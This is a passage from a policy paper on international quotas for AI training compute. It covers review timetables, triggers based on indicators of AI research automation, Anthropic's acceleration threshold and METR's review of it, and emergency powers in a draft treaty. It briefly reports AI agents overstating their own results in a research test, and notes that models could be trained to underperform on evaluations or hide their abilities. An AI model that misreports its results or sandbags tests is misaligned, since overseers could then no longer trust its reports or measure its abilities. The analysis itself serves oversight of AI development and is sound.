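| Proposal | 30 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Decision | 90 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Notice | 13 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Waiting period | 180 days | 30 days | 8 days |
| Total until the quota binds | 463 days | 91 days | 30 days |
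| Compliance by runs under way | Rest of the run, possibly months | Charged to the new quota | Charged to the new quota |

The first column allows 90 days for data, which is how often Scher and colleagues would have countries update their registers of AI chips. The other figures above the total come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and assume that no country objects.

The waiting period is the longest step and probably the easiest to shorten. Both treaties already let the parties choose a different period for a particular change. Chemical producers may need months to convert a factory, but a developer facing a lower quota can often plan a smaller training run. A shorter wait makes planning harder, so the body should publish a provisional figure as soon as it has one.

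Continuous reporting would remove most of the time needed to collect data. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, including its code, its data and the planned number of operations. The technical body can also test the finished models. With these records, the body could begin its analysis on the day of the cut-off instead of commissioning a study. But developers would have to let inspectors see their most valuable secrets throughout the year. They could also hold back efficient methods until after the cut-off to make measured drift look small. The body should therefore check later runs for methods that a developer already had at the cut-off, and correct the next quota for them.

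AI systems could shorten the analysis by checking reports for inconsistencies, running tests and fitting the trend under many different assumptions. This alone would save little time, because the 2018 evaluation took only 59 of the 600 days and overlapped with the Council's own work. It would matter more once the other steps are short, since analysis takes up almost a quarter of the one-month timetable. The systems would probably come from companies whose quotas were at stake, and in Epoch AI's research test, agents overstated their own results. The United States and China should therefore run separate analyses on different systems, and people should be able to recalculate the final figure by hand. A small error also does less harm when the next review is two months away instead of a year.

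### Deciding by default

The Convention's rule that silence means consent lets the parties decide without a meeting. Ten days is a very short time to object, since the Convention gives states that long just to acknowledge a recommendation. Scher and colleagues ask for similar speed elsewhere in their draft, where a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But a small country may have no one who can check an estimate of training efficiency in ten days, and its silence would then count as consent even though it had never really considered the question.

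If one objection can stop a change, the rule saves time only when nobody objects. A party that gains from a loose quota could object to every cut. Drafters could instead require a majority to block a cut, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect as soon as the United States and China agree, without ratification by anyone else. That is about as fast as a treaty can be, but it binds all the other parties to decisions they have no vote on.

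A better compromise is to let an objection block only the disputed part of a cut. Suppose the body estimates drift at 1.7, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2. It proposes to divide every quota by 1.7, and one party objects. Quotas would still fall by a factor of 1.4 on the planned day, and the parties would argue about the rest. The body would have to calculate the lower figure by a method agreed in advance, or the parties would dispute that figure instead. A party could also be bound by a cut it had opposed, and might eventually leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice.

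National law can also cause delay, because a company has to obey a new quota only if its country's law makes the quota binding. If that law states the quota as a number, the legislature must act after every review. The parties should instead pass laws, before the agreement takes effect, that refer to whatever figure the quota body currently publishes. Some constitutions may not let a legislature delegate that much power, and a company facing a cut would have good reason to challenge the law in court. Each government should settle whether its constitution allows such a law before it joins, because a court order suspending the quota in one country would give the others an excuse to ignore theirs.

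### Cutting every quota by the same factor

The parties can decide faster if they have only one number to agree on. Under an equal-factor cut, the body divides every party's quota by the measured drift, less any reduction the schedule has already made. Twenty parties then have to settle one measurement instead of negotiating 20 quotas, and each party's share of the total stays the same.

The 2007 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol came close to this. *Decision XIX/6* required every developed country to cut its HCFCs by 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015, and every developing country to cut them by 10% by 2015 and 35% by 2020. Each country measured its cuts from its own baseline, so relative shares within each group stayed the same. The parties still argued over the baseline. The United States wanted the average of 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later.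 The parties settled on 2009 and 2010 in exchange for larger cuts. A quota agreement should fix its starting shares once, at the outset, so that the parties don't repeat this argument at every review.

Equal cuts can be unfair to a country whose methods have improved less than its rivals'. They can also do more harm to countries with small quotas. After three cuts by a factor of 3, a country that started with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has about 7 × 10²² left, which may be too little for any useful run, while a country that started with a hundred times as much can still train large models.

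Countries could deal with such complaints in separate annual talks on shares, with any new shares applying from the next cut. Between talks, they could trade quotas. Under UNEP's text of *Article 2*, a party may transfer part of its permitted production to another if their combined total stays within the limits, and they only have to notify the secretariat. Transfers of compute quotas would also need a per-run cap to stop several countries from pooling their quotas for one very large run.

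Money also helped to secure consent to the HCFC cuts. A fund pays the extra costs that developing countries incur under the Protocol, and by 2007 it had received pledges of more than $2 billion. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between that funding and the faster schedule. A quota agreement that requires countries to accept rapid cuts without a new vote may need to include a comparable benefit for them, such as access to computation for medical research.

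### Runs that have already started

If a new quota applied to every run at once, a developer could lose months of work on a model that was legal when training began. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires countries to halt any run they discover above the thresholds until the technical body approves it. Taken literally, this would include runs that began under an older, higher threshold. The partly trained model would still exist after the run stopped, so inspectors would have to guard it or make sure the developer destroyed it.

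The danger of letting the run finish is limited because a developer mostly uses the methods it chose at the start, so the run's training efficiency stays close to its first-day level. If the old quota was still within the tolerated drift on that day, the finished model should be too. This holds only if the developer can't make the run larger or switch to better methods halfway through. The reports that Scher and colleagues require before each run would provide a record to check against. Their technical body would also approve in advance any small changes the developer could make during training.

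Under an annual quota, the body can let a run already under way finish and count its remaining compute against the new quota. Suppose a developer has 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, released at 1 × 10²⁴ a month, and on 1 May it starts a four-month run that uses the full allowance. On 1 July the quota falls by half. The run uses 2 × 10²⁴ in July and August, while the new quota releases only 1 × 10²⁴. The developer makes up the difference by training nothing in September and October, so its total use from July to October equals what the new quota allows.

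A per-run cap has no balance from which a developer could repay the excess, so it needs rules for which unfinished runs may be completed. A useful model is how the Montreal Protocol treated factories that were unfinished when the parties concluded it on 16 September 1987. UNEP's text of *Article 2* let a country add such a factory's output to its baseline only if the factory was under construction or contracted by that date. The factory also had to appear in national legislation before 1 January 1987 and be complete by the end of 1990, and the country's consumption had to stay below a fixed amount per person. The January date prevented countries from qualifying by hurriedly planning factories in the last months of the negotiations.

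For a per-run cap, a sensible rule would let a run finish under the old limit if it had used at least a tenth of its planned FLOP by the data cut-off. Registration alone should not be enough, because developers could register runs they had no firm plan to carry out. The run would also have to stay within its registered size and methods and end by a set date. A run that started after the cut-off would have to fit the new cap if it was still going when that cap took effect.

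### The rush before a review

A developer that knows the date of the next cut has a reason to start a large run the day before, when the quota is loosest. If each cut exactly offsets the efficiency gains since the previous one, a run started that day gets more effective compute than one started a day later, by the same factor as the cut. With efficiency rising 9-fold a year, that factor is 9 for yearly cuts, 1.4 for cuts every two months and 1.2 for monthly cuts. Developers would rearrange a year's plans to gain a factor of 9, but probably not to gain 20%, so frequent small cuts are the best protection against a rush.

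Releasing an annual quota month by month also helps, because a developer can't use the whole year's allowance in the weeks before a cut. For a per-run cap, the body could pick the data cut-off at random from a period of several weeks and announce it only afterwards, so developers wouldn't know how late they could start a run and still finish it under the old limit. This would also make planning harder for developers who aren't trying to avoid the cut, so it is worth using only if cuts are large.

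Parties should above all avoid basing future quotas on how much computation each developer uses. In 2007, *Decision XIX/6* set the HCFC baseline for developing countries as the average of their production and consumption in 2009 and 2010. A country that produced more HCFCs in those years would have gained a higher limit for every later stage of the phase-out. If a quota agreement based each party's share on the next year's training, developers would have the same reason to train as much as they could.

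## Setting triggers that start a review early

Scheduled reviews respond slowly to a jump in training efficiency, though they work well when efficiency rises at roughly the expected pace. Suppose a quota body has a data cut-off every six months and then needs one month to revise a quota. If a developer starts using a method that triples efficiency two weeks after a cut-off, the quota stays three times too loose for six and a half months. A trigger is a measured condition, agreed in advance, that starts a review or changes a quota. If the body checked for such jumps every month and a trigger started the review at once, the corrected quota would take effect after about six weeks.

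### Reviewing by date or by event

Control engineers face the same choice when they decide whether a machine should correct itself at fixed times or only when its error gets too large. Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson compared the two methods in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002). In a simple version, the error changes at random, is equally likely to rise or fall, and can be reset to zero by a controller.

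Suppose the expected squared error grows by 1 for each month since the last reset. If the controller resets the error to zero every four months, the expected squared error climbs from 0 to 4 between resets and averages 2. If the controller instead resets only when the error reaches 2 in either direction, resets still come every four months on average, but the squared error averages only 0.67. The average is a third as large because the controller never resets when the error is near zero.

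This result assumes a controller that watches the error constantly, measures it exactly and corrects it instantly, which a quota body can't fully do. It also assumes that the error has no trend, whereas training efficiency mostly rises. If efficiency rose at a constant, known rate, drift would reach any given level at regular intervals, and a calendar would work as well as a trigger. The advantage of triggers comes from the part of the growth that nobody predicted. They therefore fit well with scheduled reductions, which leave only the forecasting error to correct.

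For example, suppose efficiency doubles over six months and then doubles again over the next two. Reviews at four and eight months would find drifts of 1.6 and 2.5. Reviews triggered when drift reached 2 would also happen twice, at six and eight months, but drift would never exceed 2 (ignoring the revision lag).

A trigger won't fire if a measurement fails or a developer hides its data, so a trigger that hasn't fired doesn't show that nothing has happened. The parties should therefore use triggers only to bring a review forward, and keep the scheduled date in case none fires.

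### Early signs of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this. Several concern human oversight of the research, which matters less for a quota. The table lists the more useful measures, along with tests of models trained just under the limit.

| Indicator | Type | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
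|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Early sign | Developers and outside testers | Real research is messier than the tests |
| How researchers spend their time | Early sign | Developers | Shifts when a company's priorities change |
| Split of computation between uses | Early sign | Developers, and partly inspectors | Companies define the uses differently |
| Computation's share of research spending | Early sign | Developers | Moves with chip prices |
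| Number of researchers | Weak early sign | Developers, and partly public | Can rise while automation advances |
| FLOP needed to reach a fixed score | Direct measure | Inspectors and testers | May require extra training runs |
| Tests of models just under the limit | Direct measure | Quota body | Developers can hide a model's abilities |

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. The lag matters less for a quota, because automation should come before the efficiency gains it produces. A lagging measure of automation can therefore still give early warning of drift.

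Research-task scores are the easiest to collect, since developers already publish many of them, but they are the least direct evidence of what the quota body wants to know. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities these tasks test are also getting harder to measure.

A trigger based on scores of model ability should use how fast the scores rise instead of a particular score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time were systematically wrong.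 A trigger set at a 40-hour horizon could therefore fire more than a full doubling too early or too late, while one set at a doubling time of three months would be much less sensitive to the same error. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time too.

The split of computation between internal use and customers may be the most informative early sign. If a company runs more AI systems for its own research, the internal share should rise relative to the customer share. Suppose the share used for internal agents rises from 10% to 30% in a year, while the share for customers stays at 50%. Growth in the whole business can't explain that change, but heavier use of AI in research could. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's resources and productivity to its rivals.

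Computation's share of research spending is easier to get from ordinary accounts. Without a quota, a rising share is ambiguous, since the company might be training larger models. A binding overall cap removes much of that ambiguity. If developers can't increase their training computation but their spending on computation keeps rising faster than their wage bill, they are probably running more AI systems to do research, unless chips have become more expensive.

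Records of how researchers spend their time could show a shift from writing code to instructing agents and checking their work, but collecting them would require tracking software, which employees may dislike. Headcount is harder to interpret. A company that needs fewer people may cut staff, but people can become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so hiring may continue until late in the process. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest cause of the company's speed-up.

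Some popular indicators get close to their maximum before they become useful as triggers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share of merged code written by the company's model Claude rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The rise was a good sign that research was changing, but the share can now grow by less than 20 percentage points, however much faster research becomes.

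Staff surveys are easy to run but can be unreliable. METR reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in February 2026 to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but asked for more indicators that would give earlier warning.

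None of these indicators reliably shows how large the drift is. If a single human task, such as choosing the direction of research, still slowed the rest, the indicators would look alarming while efficiency rose no faster than before. If AI then took over that task, progress could speed up sharply while the indicators barely changed.

### Direct measures and secret gains

The direct measures come closer to measuring drift itself. One is the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed score, which Chan and colleagues rate as moderately to highly feasible to measure. Another is the testing of declared models under Article XIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A quota body should focus these tests on models trained just under the limit, because they show what the current quota permits.

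These tests can use existing models as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. If a new model scored equally well after 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a per-run cap of 10²⁴, efficiency would have risen by a factor of about 4.4 since R1. A single comparison can mislead, so the body would repeat it with several old models.

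Developers hold most of the data on early signs, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Inspectors can check some of the data themselves. In the scheme by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. This gives a rough measure of how computation is split, although it doesn't distinguish a company's own agents from its customers' use.

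If a developer uses a secret method in a declared run, the finished model will score higher than its FLOP would predict, and the tests should reveal this unless the developer has trained the model to do badly on them. A method that the developer has found but not used is harder to detect. It doesn't loosen the quota yet, but a developer could save up three methods that each raise efficiency by half and use them all in one run, for a sudden 3.4-fold gain. Interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues would use to enforce their limits on research, are probably the only ways to learn of such methods in advance.

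### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The closest thing to a working trigger is a threshold that Anthropic set for itself in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in July, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the acceleration test, the company must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

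The earlier rate is either the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, whichever is higher. The company took several attempts to settle this wording. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that readers of a February version could have taken "doubling" to refer to researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it referred to progress in capabilities.

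The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which saw both versions, calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

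METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, concluded from METR's other findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

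Anthropic and METR were looking at much the same evidence, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 has almost no practical meaning. With baseline growth of ninefold a year, the example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows 76-fold a year at an acceleration of 1.97 and 81-fold at 2, so a threshold of 2 separates two nearly identical cases. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's later estimate of 1.9, which has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval corresponds to annual growth of between 27-fold and about 470-fold, which differ by a factor of 17.

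When an estimate is close to a threshold, small choices in the analysis, such as the baseline, decide whether the threshold has been crossed. If the proper baseline were 20% faster than the one METR used, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The standard of proof matters at least as much. On METR's figures, the company has crossed the threshold of 2 if only the top of the interval has to reach it, but not if the central estimate or the bottom does. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, but it doesn't state how sure the company must be that the doubling has occurred. A quota agreement should specify both the baseline and the standard of proof.

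Disputes about such a line take time. METR's review came out 113 days after 15 July. If efficiency rises 9-fold a year, drift over 113 days is almost exactly 2, so a quota with a tolerated drift of 2 would have used up its whole tolerance before outsiders learned that the answer was in doubt. The estimates also rose quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more only about six weeks before METR's 1.9, although part of the rise came from adding newer internal models.

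A precise threshold is harder to maintain when crossing it has severe consequences. Under Anthropic's current policy, when a model crosses the threshold, the company commits to outside review of any risk report with significant redactions and recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but it doesn't have to stop anything. An earlier version had a binary trigger that would have stopped training unless the company could be sure of safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that trigger partly because a commitment by one firm made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". A quota that binds every party would weaken that argument, but a government facing a large automatic cut would still have a strong motive to dispute the measurement.

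Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences. That seems right for a quota too. If the first level only starts closer monitoring, the parties have less reason to dispute whether a developer has reached it.

### Coffee quotas that followed the price

The International Coffee Agreement shows that states will accept quotas that change with a published number. For much of the 1980s, it limited the coffee that producing countries could export to importing members, to keep the price between 120 and 140 US cents a pound. The International Coffee Organization calculated a moving average of market prices, so that one unusual day of trading would not change anyone's quota. Export quotas tightened when this average fell below agreed levels and loosened when it rose. A sustained price above 150 cents suspended the quotas.

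A drought in Brazil pushed prices past that upper limit, and the quotas lapsed in February 1986. Prices fell below the target range in early 1987, but the quotas didn't return until October because the members couldn't agree on how to divide them among producers. In July 1989 another dispute over shares ended the quotas permanently. The organisation's average price fell from about 116 cents in 1988 to about 53 in 1992.

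The coffee agreement's price trigger could change the total quota without a new negotiation as long as members agreed on how to share it, but it couldn't settle the shares. Brazil wanted to keep its large share, while importers such as the United States wanted more of the milder coffees that other countries grew. Importers also objected to exporters selling their surplus cheaply to countries outside the agreement. This supports handling disputes over shares of a compute quota separately from changes to its total. It also suggests that a trigger that can suspend a quota needs an equally automatic way to restore it.

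Coffee had the advantage of a public price that thousands of buyers and sellers with opposing interests helped set, and any member could check the average. Nobody trades training efficiency on a market, so the parties to a compute quota have to build an indicator they trust before they can attach consequences to it.

### A trigger with two levels

A workable trigger for a compute quota would have a warning level that starts closer monitoring and an action level that starts a review. For example, a quota body might tolerate a drift of 2, schedule reviews every six months, have a one-month revision lag and cut quotas 9-fold a year by schedule. It would check efficiency every month and count only excess drift, meaning drift that the scheduled cuts haven't already removed.

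The action level has to be below 2, because efficiency keeps rising until the new quota binds. The body may notice the crossing up to a month late and then needs a month to revise the quota. In general:

action level = *D* / e^((*g* − *g₀*)(*C* + *L*))

Here *C* is the time between checks, and the other symbols mean the same as in the interval formula. At the top of the planning range, efficiency rises 27-fold a year against scheduled cuts of 9-fold, so excess drift triples each year and grows by a factor of 1.2 in two months. The highest safe action level is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.67. The parties might choose 1.6, with a warning level of 1.3. Without scheduled cuts, the highest safe level would be only 1.15, which is probably too close to 1 to distinguish from measurement error.

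At that pace, excess drift reaches 1.3 after about three months and 1.6 after about five, so the trigger starts a review only slightly earlier than the six-monthly schedule would. It helps far more after a sudden jump, such as a new method that doubles efficiency within a month. Even with the trigger, if efficiency rose at ten times its historical pace, excess drift could reach about 7 before the new quota took effect.

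**Warning level.** Any of the early signs, or a single direct measurement of 1.3, could trigger a warning. For example, the parties might agree that a warning is triggered if the share of a company's computation used by its own agents doubles within six months. The body would then test more models, ask for data weekly and begin drafting a revision, but it wouldn't cut anyone's quota. This keeps routine checks light, which matters because frequent testing can lower the quality of the tests. After finishing a round of safety evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

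Early signs should not be enough to start a cut, since they show that research is changing but not by how much. The **action level** should require two independent direct measures to reach 1.6. One could be the tests of models trained just under the limit. For the other, the body could use a developer's reported code to train two models with the same number of FLOP, one using the methods of the last cut-off and one using the latest methods. The difference would show the gain without relying on the developer's finished model. Two indexes built from the same test scores would not be independent, because a leaked test could raise both. Once both measures reach 1.6, the review should set the size of the cut from the measured drift. The exact threshold would then matter little, because a reading of 1.61 would lead to a cut only slightly larger than a reading of 1.59 would at the next scheduled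 review. The agreement must separately settle who may change the quotas at this point.

**Ending a warning.** If monthly readings ran 1.28, 1.32, 1.27 and 1.33, a single warning level of 1.3 would switch the extra monitoring on or off every month. To avoid this, the quota body could keep the warning in force until excess drift had stayed below 1.1 for two months in a row, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Excess drift might fall that far because scheduled cuts had overtaken the real gains. After a review, the body would start counting again from the new cut-off.

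Withheld data should count as a warning after the first missed deadline and start a review after the second, because a developer that expects a bad reading may prefer to send none. The review should assume the fastest pace in the planning range for that developer, since a milder assumption would reward a company for hiding a worse result. Only the responsible party's quota should be cut on that assumption. Otherwise, one company could reduce everyone's compute by withholding data. The quota body should also distinguish between data withheld from inspectors and data withheld only from the public. METR could read much of what Anthropic later redacted, and a quota body would need at least as much access.

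### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

Any trigger will sometimes fire when nothing has happened and sometimes stay quiet when something has. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 review periods, efficiency jumps enough to justify an early review. Each of two indicators detects 90% of the jumps, but each also gives a false alarm in 20% of the quiet periods. If their errors are independent, the parties face this choice:

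| Rule for starting a review | Jumps detected | Jumps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either indicator is enough | 19.8 | 0.2 | 28.8 |
| One chosen indicator | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| Both indicators must agree | 16.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Quiet periods are four times as common as jumps, so nearly half of the alarms from a single indicator are false, even though the indicator is right most of the time. Requiring both indicators cuts the false alarms from 16 to about 3 but misses 1.8 more jumps. That is about seven fewer false alarms for each additional missed jump, and the ratio is the same between the first and second rows. Relying on one indicator is therefore never the best choice in this example. The parties should act on either indicator if missing a jump does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm, and otherwise wait for both.

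The comparison helps explain why the warning and action levels need different rules. A false warning leads to some extra testing, which is far less than a seventh of the harm from missing a real jump, so any single sign should be enough to trigger a warning. A false action alarm occupies governments for a month and may lead to an unjustified cut, so it is worth waiting for two measures to agree. A jump that only one measure detects would still trigger the warning, and the body would be examining it closely.

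These figures get worse if the indicators' errors are correlated. If both indicators relied on the same flawed tests, requiring both would produce as many false alarms as requiring one. Monthly checks also give errors more chances to occur. An action trigger with a 5% false alarm rate each month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The body could require two successive high readings, much as the coffee agreement averaged prices over time. But the second reading takes another month, during which efficiency rises by a factor of 1.2 if it is growing 9-fold a year, or 1.3 if it is growing 27-fold. If the first reading is very high, say an excess drift above 2, the body should start the review without waiting for a second.

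## Giving someone the power to change quotas in an emergency

Even if a quota body can revise a quota in one month, the old quota stays in force until the revision is finished. This delay matters little at the historical pace, when training efficiency rises only about 9% in thirty days, but at ten times that pace efficiency rises about 2.5-fold. An emergency adjustment temporarily changes quotas before the ordinary procedure is complete, mainly to protect against growth that fast or a single large discovery. Somebody has to hold the power to make the adjustment, and governments will want to know how that person could misuse it.

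### One case under the thirty-day clause

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives this power to the Director-General, who heads its technical body. The Director-General can normally only propose new limits, but may change FLOP thresholds immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The Director-General may also change the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor and the boundaries of restricted research in the same way. A change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

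Suppose the per-run cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. In May the body tests a model trained just under this limit and finds that efficiency has tripled since the parties set the cap. Further tests give the same result. On 1 June the Director-General lowers the cap to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which restores the original effective compute. The Council discusses the change during June. One member approves and the other vetoes it, so on 1 July the cap returns to 10²⁴ FLOP.

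The parties are now worse off than when the order began. Drift has grown from 3 to 3.6 if efficiency rises 9-fold a year, or to about 7.4 if it rises at ten times the historical pace. Developers who expected the veto could also have spent June preparing large runs to start on 1 July.

At that faster pace, efficiency doubles every 23 days, so a week before the thirty-day order expires, the reduced cap is already twice as high as it should be. An order that lowered the cap by about 3% each day would keep up with the efficiency gains.

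The veto is the most obvious weakness. The draft gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for the first thirty days, so one member could perhaps cancel an emergency cut on the day the Director-General announced it.

The wording doesn't clearly limit the power to cuts either. A government under cyberattack might ask the Director-General to raise the cap so that it could train a better defensive model. If the cap rose to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 12,400 A100 chips at full speed could complete a run of that size in the thirty days before the order expired, and the model would still exist afterward.

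The draft also does not forbid a series of orders. The thirty-day limit seems to rule out repeating the same change without approval, but a Director-General who lost the vote could set the cap at 3.2 × 10²³ instead of 3.3 × 10²³ and call it a new change. Someone who believed the danger was real would be tempted to do this, and the veto would then have very little effect.

The most serious problem is that one official, by lowering a threshold, could change overnight which training runs might justify a lawful attack. This follows from two other articles. Under the draft's definitions, the parties must assume that any AI development which exceeds the training limits without the technical body's authorisation aims at superintelligence. Such development can justify "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, though the draft reserves these for a last resort,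 normally after sanctions.

Two other powers in the draft make the veto less damaging. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. If China vetoed an emergency cut, American inspectors could refuse to approve new Chinese runs one by one, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. The technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. These pauses have no thirty-day limit, though a Council member could presumably veto them too. A quota agreement that copied the emergency clause without these powers would have no fallback after a veto.

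### Temporary drug bans

US drug law has had an emergency power for four decades, for a similar reason. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the new version until the government bans that too. The ordinary procedure is slow because the U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to offer a hearing and get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health secretary, who can block the ban.

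The Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States*, which defended the law before the Supreme Court, describes a faster route that Congress added in 1984. The Attorney General, who delegates the task to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), may put a drug in the most restricted category to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The agency must consider the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. It must also give thirty days' notice and consider the health secretary's comments, but it doesn't need the secretary's consent.

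An order originally lasted one year, and the agency could add six months if it had begun the procedure for a permanent ban. Congress doubled both periods in 2012, according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile. FindLaw's *Temporary scheduling* sets out the current limits, which are two years, plus a third while the permanent procedure is pending. The order ends early if that procedure finishes first.

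In one case, DEA used almost all of the eighteen months that a temporary ban could last. It temporarily banned a stimulant called 4-methylaminorex on 15 October 1987, extended the order two days before the first year ran out, and proposed a permanent ban the next day. The permanent ban took effect on 13 April 1989, two days before the extension would have expired. A quota body with a generous time limit would probably use most of it too.

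The temporary order also had lasting effects. In January 1989 police found a laboratory for the drug in the bedroom of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A court sentenced them to 42 and 27 months in prison for making a drug that was illegal only under the temporary order. The Toubys argued that Congress could not give an official the power to decide what was a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1991.

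Most temporary drug bans become permanent. DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025) lists 26 substances that the agency temporarily banned between 1985 and 2003. The agency extended the orders for 24 and permanently banned 23. Two orders expired after a year, and the agency released one substance from control. In one of the 23 cases, the extension ran out more than seven months before the permanent ban took effect, so the emergency control lapsed while the agency still wanted it. We can't tell from these counts whether the agency chose its targets well or whether a ban, once in force, is hard to drop. Either way, a government that accepts an emergency clause should expect most emergency cuts to last.

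A temporary order can also last past its time limit if the legislature keeps extending it. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) suggests that the agency never sought a permanent ban because the class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. Congress extended the order in 2020 and several times after that. Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reports that the ban became permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began.

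Courts have little control over these orders while they are in force. The usual right to challenge a ban directly doesn't apply until the permanent procedure ends. The appeals court in the Touby case thought a defendant might still contest an order when prosecuted under it, but a company can't ask a court in advance whether an order is valid.

### Emergency fishery rules

American fishery law is a closer model for a quota agreement, because it regulates how much of a resource people may use and gives a role to councils representing several interests. Under the U.S. Code's *Other requirements and authority* section, the Secretary of Commerce may issue emergency rules if there is an emergency or a fishery needs interim measures against overfishing. Regional councils can ask for such rules. The Secretary must act if a council's voting members are unanimous, and may still act if they are divided.

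If one member dissents, the Secretary may therefore still act but is no longer required to. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, one dissenting government ends the measure.

The Secretary has to publish the reasons with the rule. A rule lasts up to 180 days, and the Secretary can extend it once, for up to 186 more, if the public has had a chance to comment. To extend a rule that a council recommended, the council must also be working on a permanent solution. The Secretary can end a rule early, but needs the council's agreement if the council asked for it. Rules responding to oil spills and public health emergencies can last as long as the emergency does.

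The law allows a court challenge within 30 days. The government has 45 days to respond, and the court must speed up the case if the challenger asks. The emergency rule normally stays in effect during the case because the usual provision for suspending a rule under court review doesn't apply.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Temporary drug ban | Emergency fishery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Director-General | DEA, for the Attorney General | Secretary of Commerce |
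| Notice before it binds | None | 30 days | None specified |
| First period | 30 days | 2 years | 180 days |
| Extension | With the Council's approval, no set limit | Up to 1 year, if a permanent procedure is pending | Up to 186 days, once |
| Court review | None specified | Not directly | Within 30 days, while the rule stays in force |

Several of these features would suit a quota. Both American laws link an extension to work on a permanent rule, which stops an official from using temporary orders to avoid the ordinary procedure. The fishery law lets a court correct a mistake without giving every challenger a way to suspend the rule. But thirty days' notice, which gives drug makers fair warning, would let AI developers start large runs under the old limit. Terms measured in years are also far too long. If efficiency rose 9-fold a year, a quota fixed for two years would be 81 times too loose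 by the end.

### The case for a strong technical body

Speed is the main argument for letting the quota body act without a vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have the power to revise compute thresholds quickly, and suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide on new ones. Governments would struggle to judge such tests in a few days, but a permanent staff that already has the data could do it. Acting too soon is also safer than acting too late, since an unnecessary cut is easier to reverse than the effects of missing a necessary one.

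A neutral body may also find it easier to act than the United States or China would. If the United States proposed an emergency cut just as a Chinese company was about to start an important run, China would suspect an attempt to hold the company back. The United States would be just as suspicious if the roles were reversed. Both governments would at least find it harder to dismiss a cut proposed by an official they had both appointed.

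### Abuse, leaks and consent

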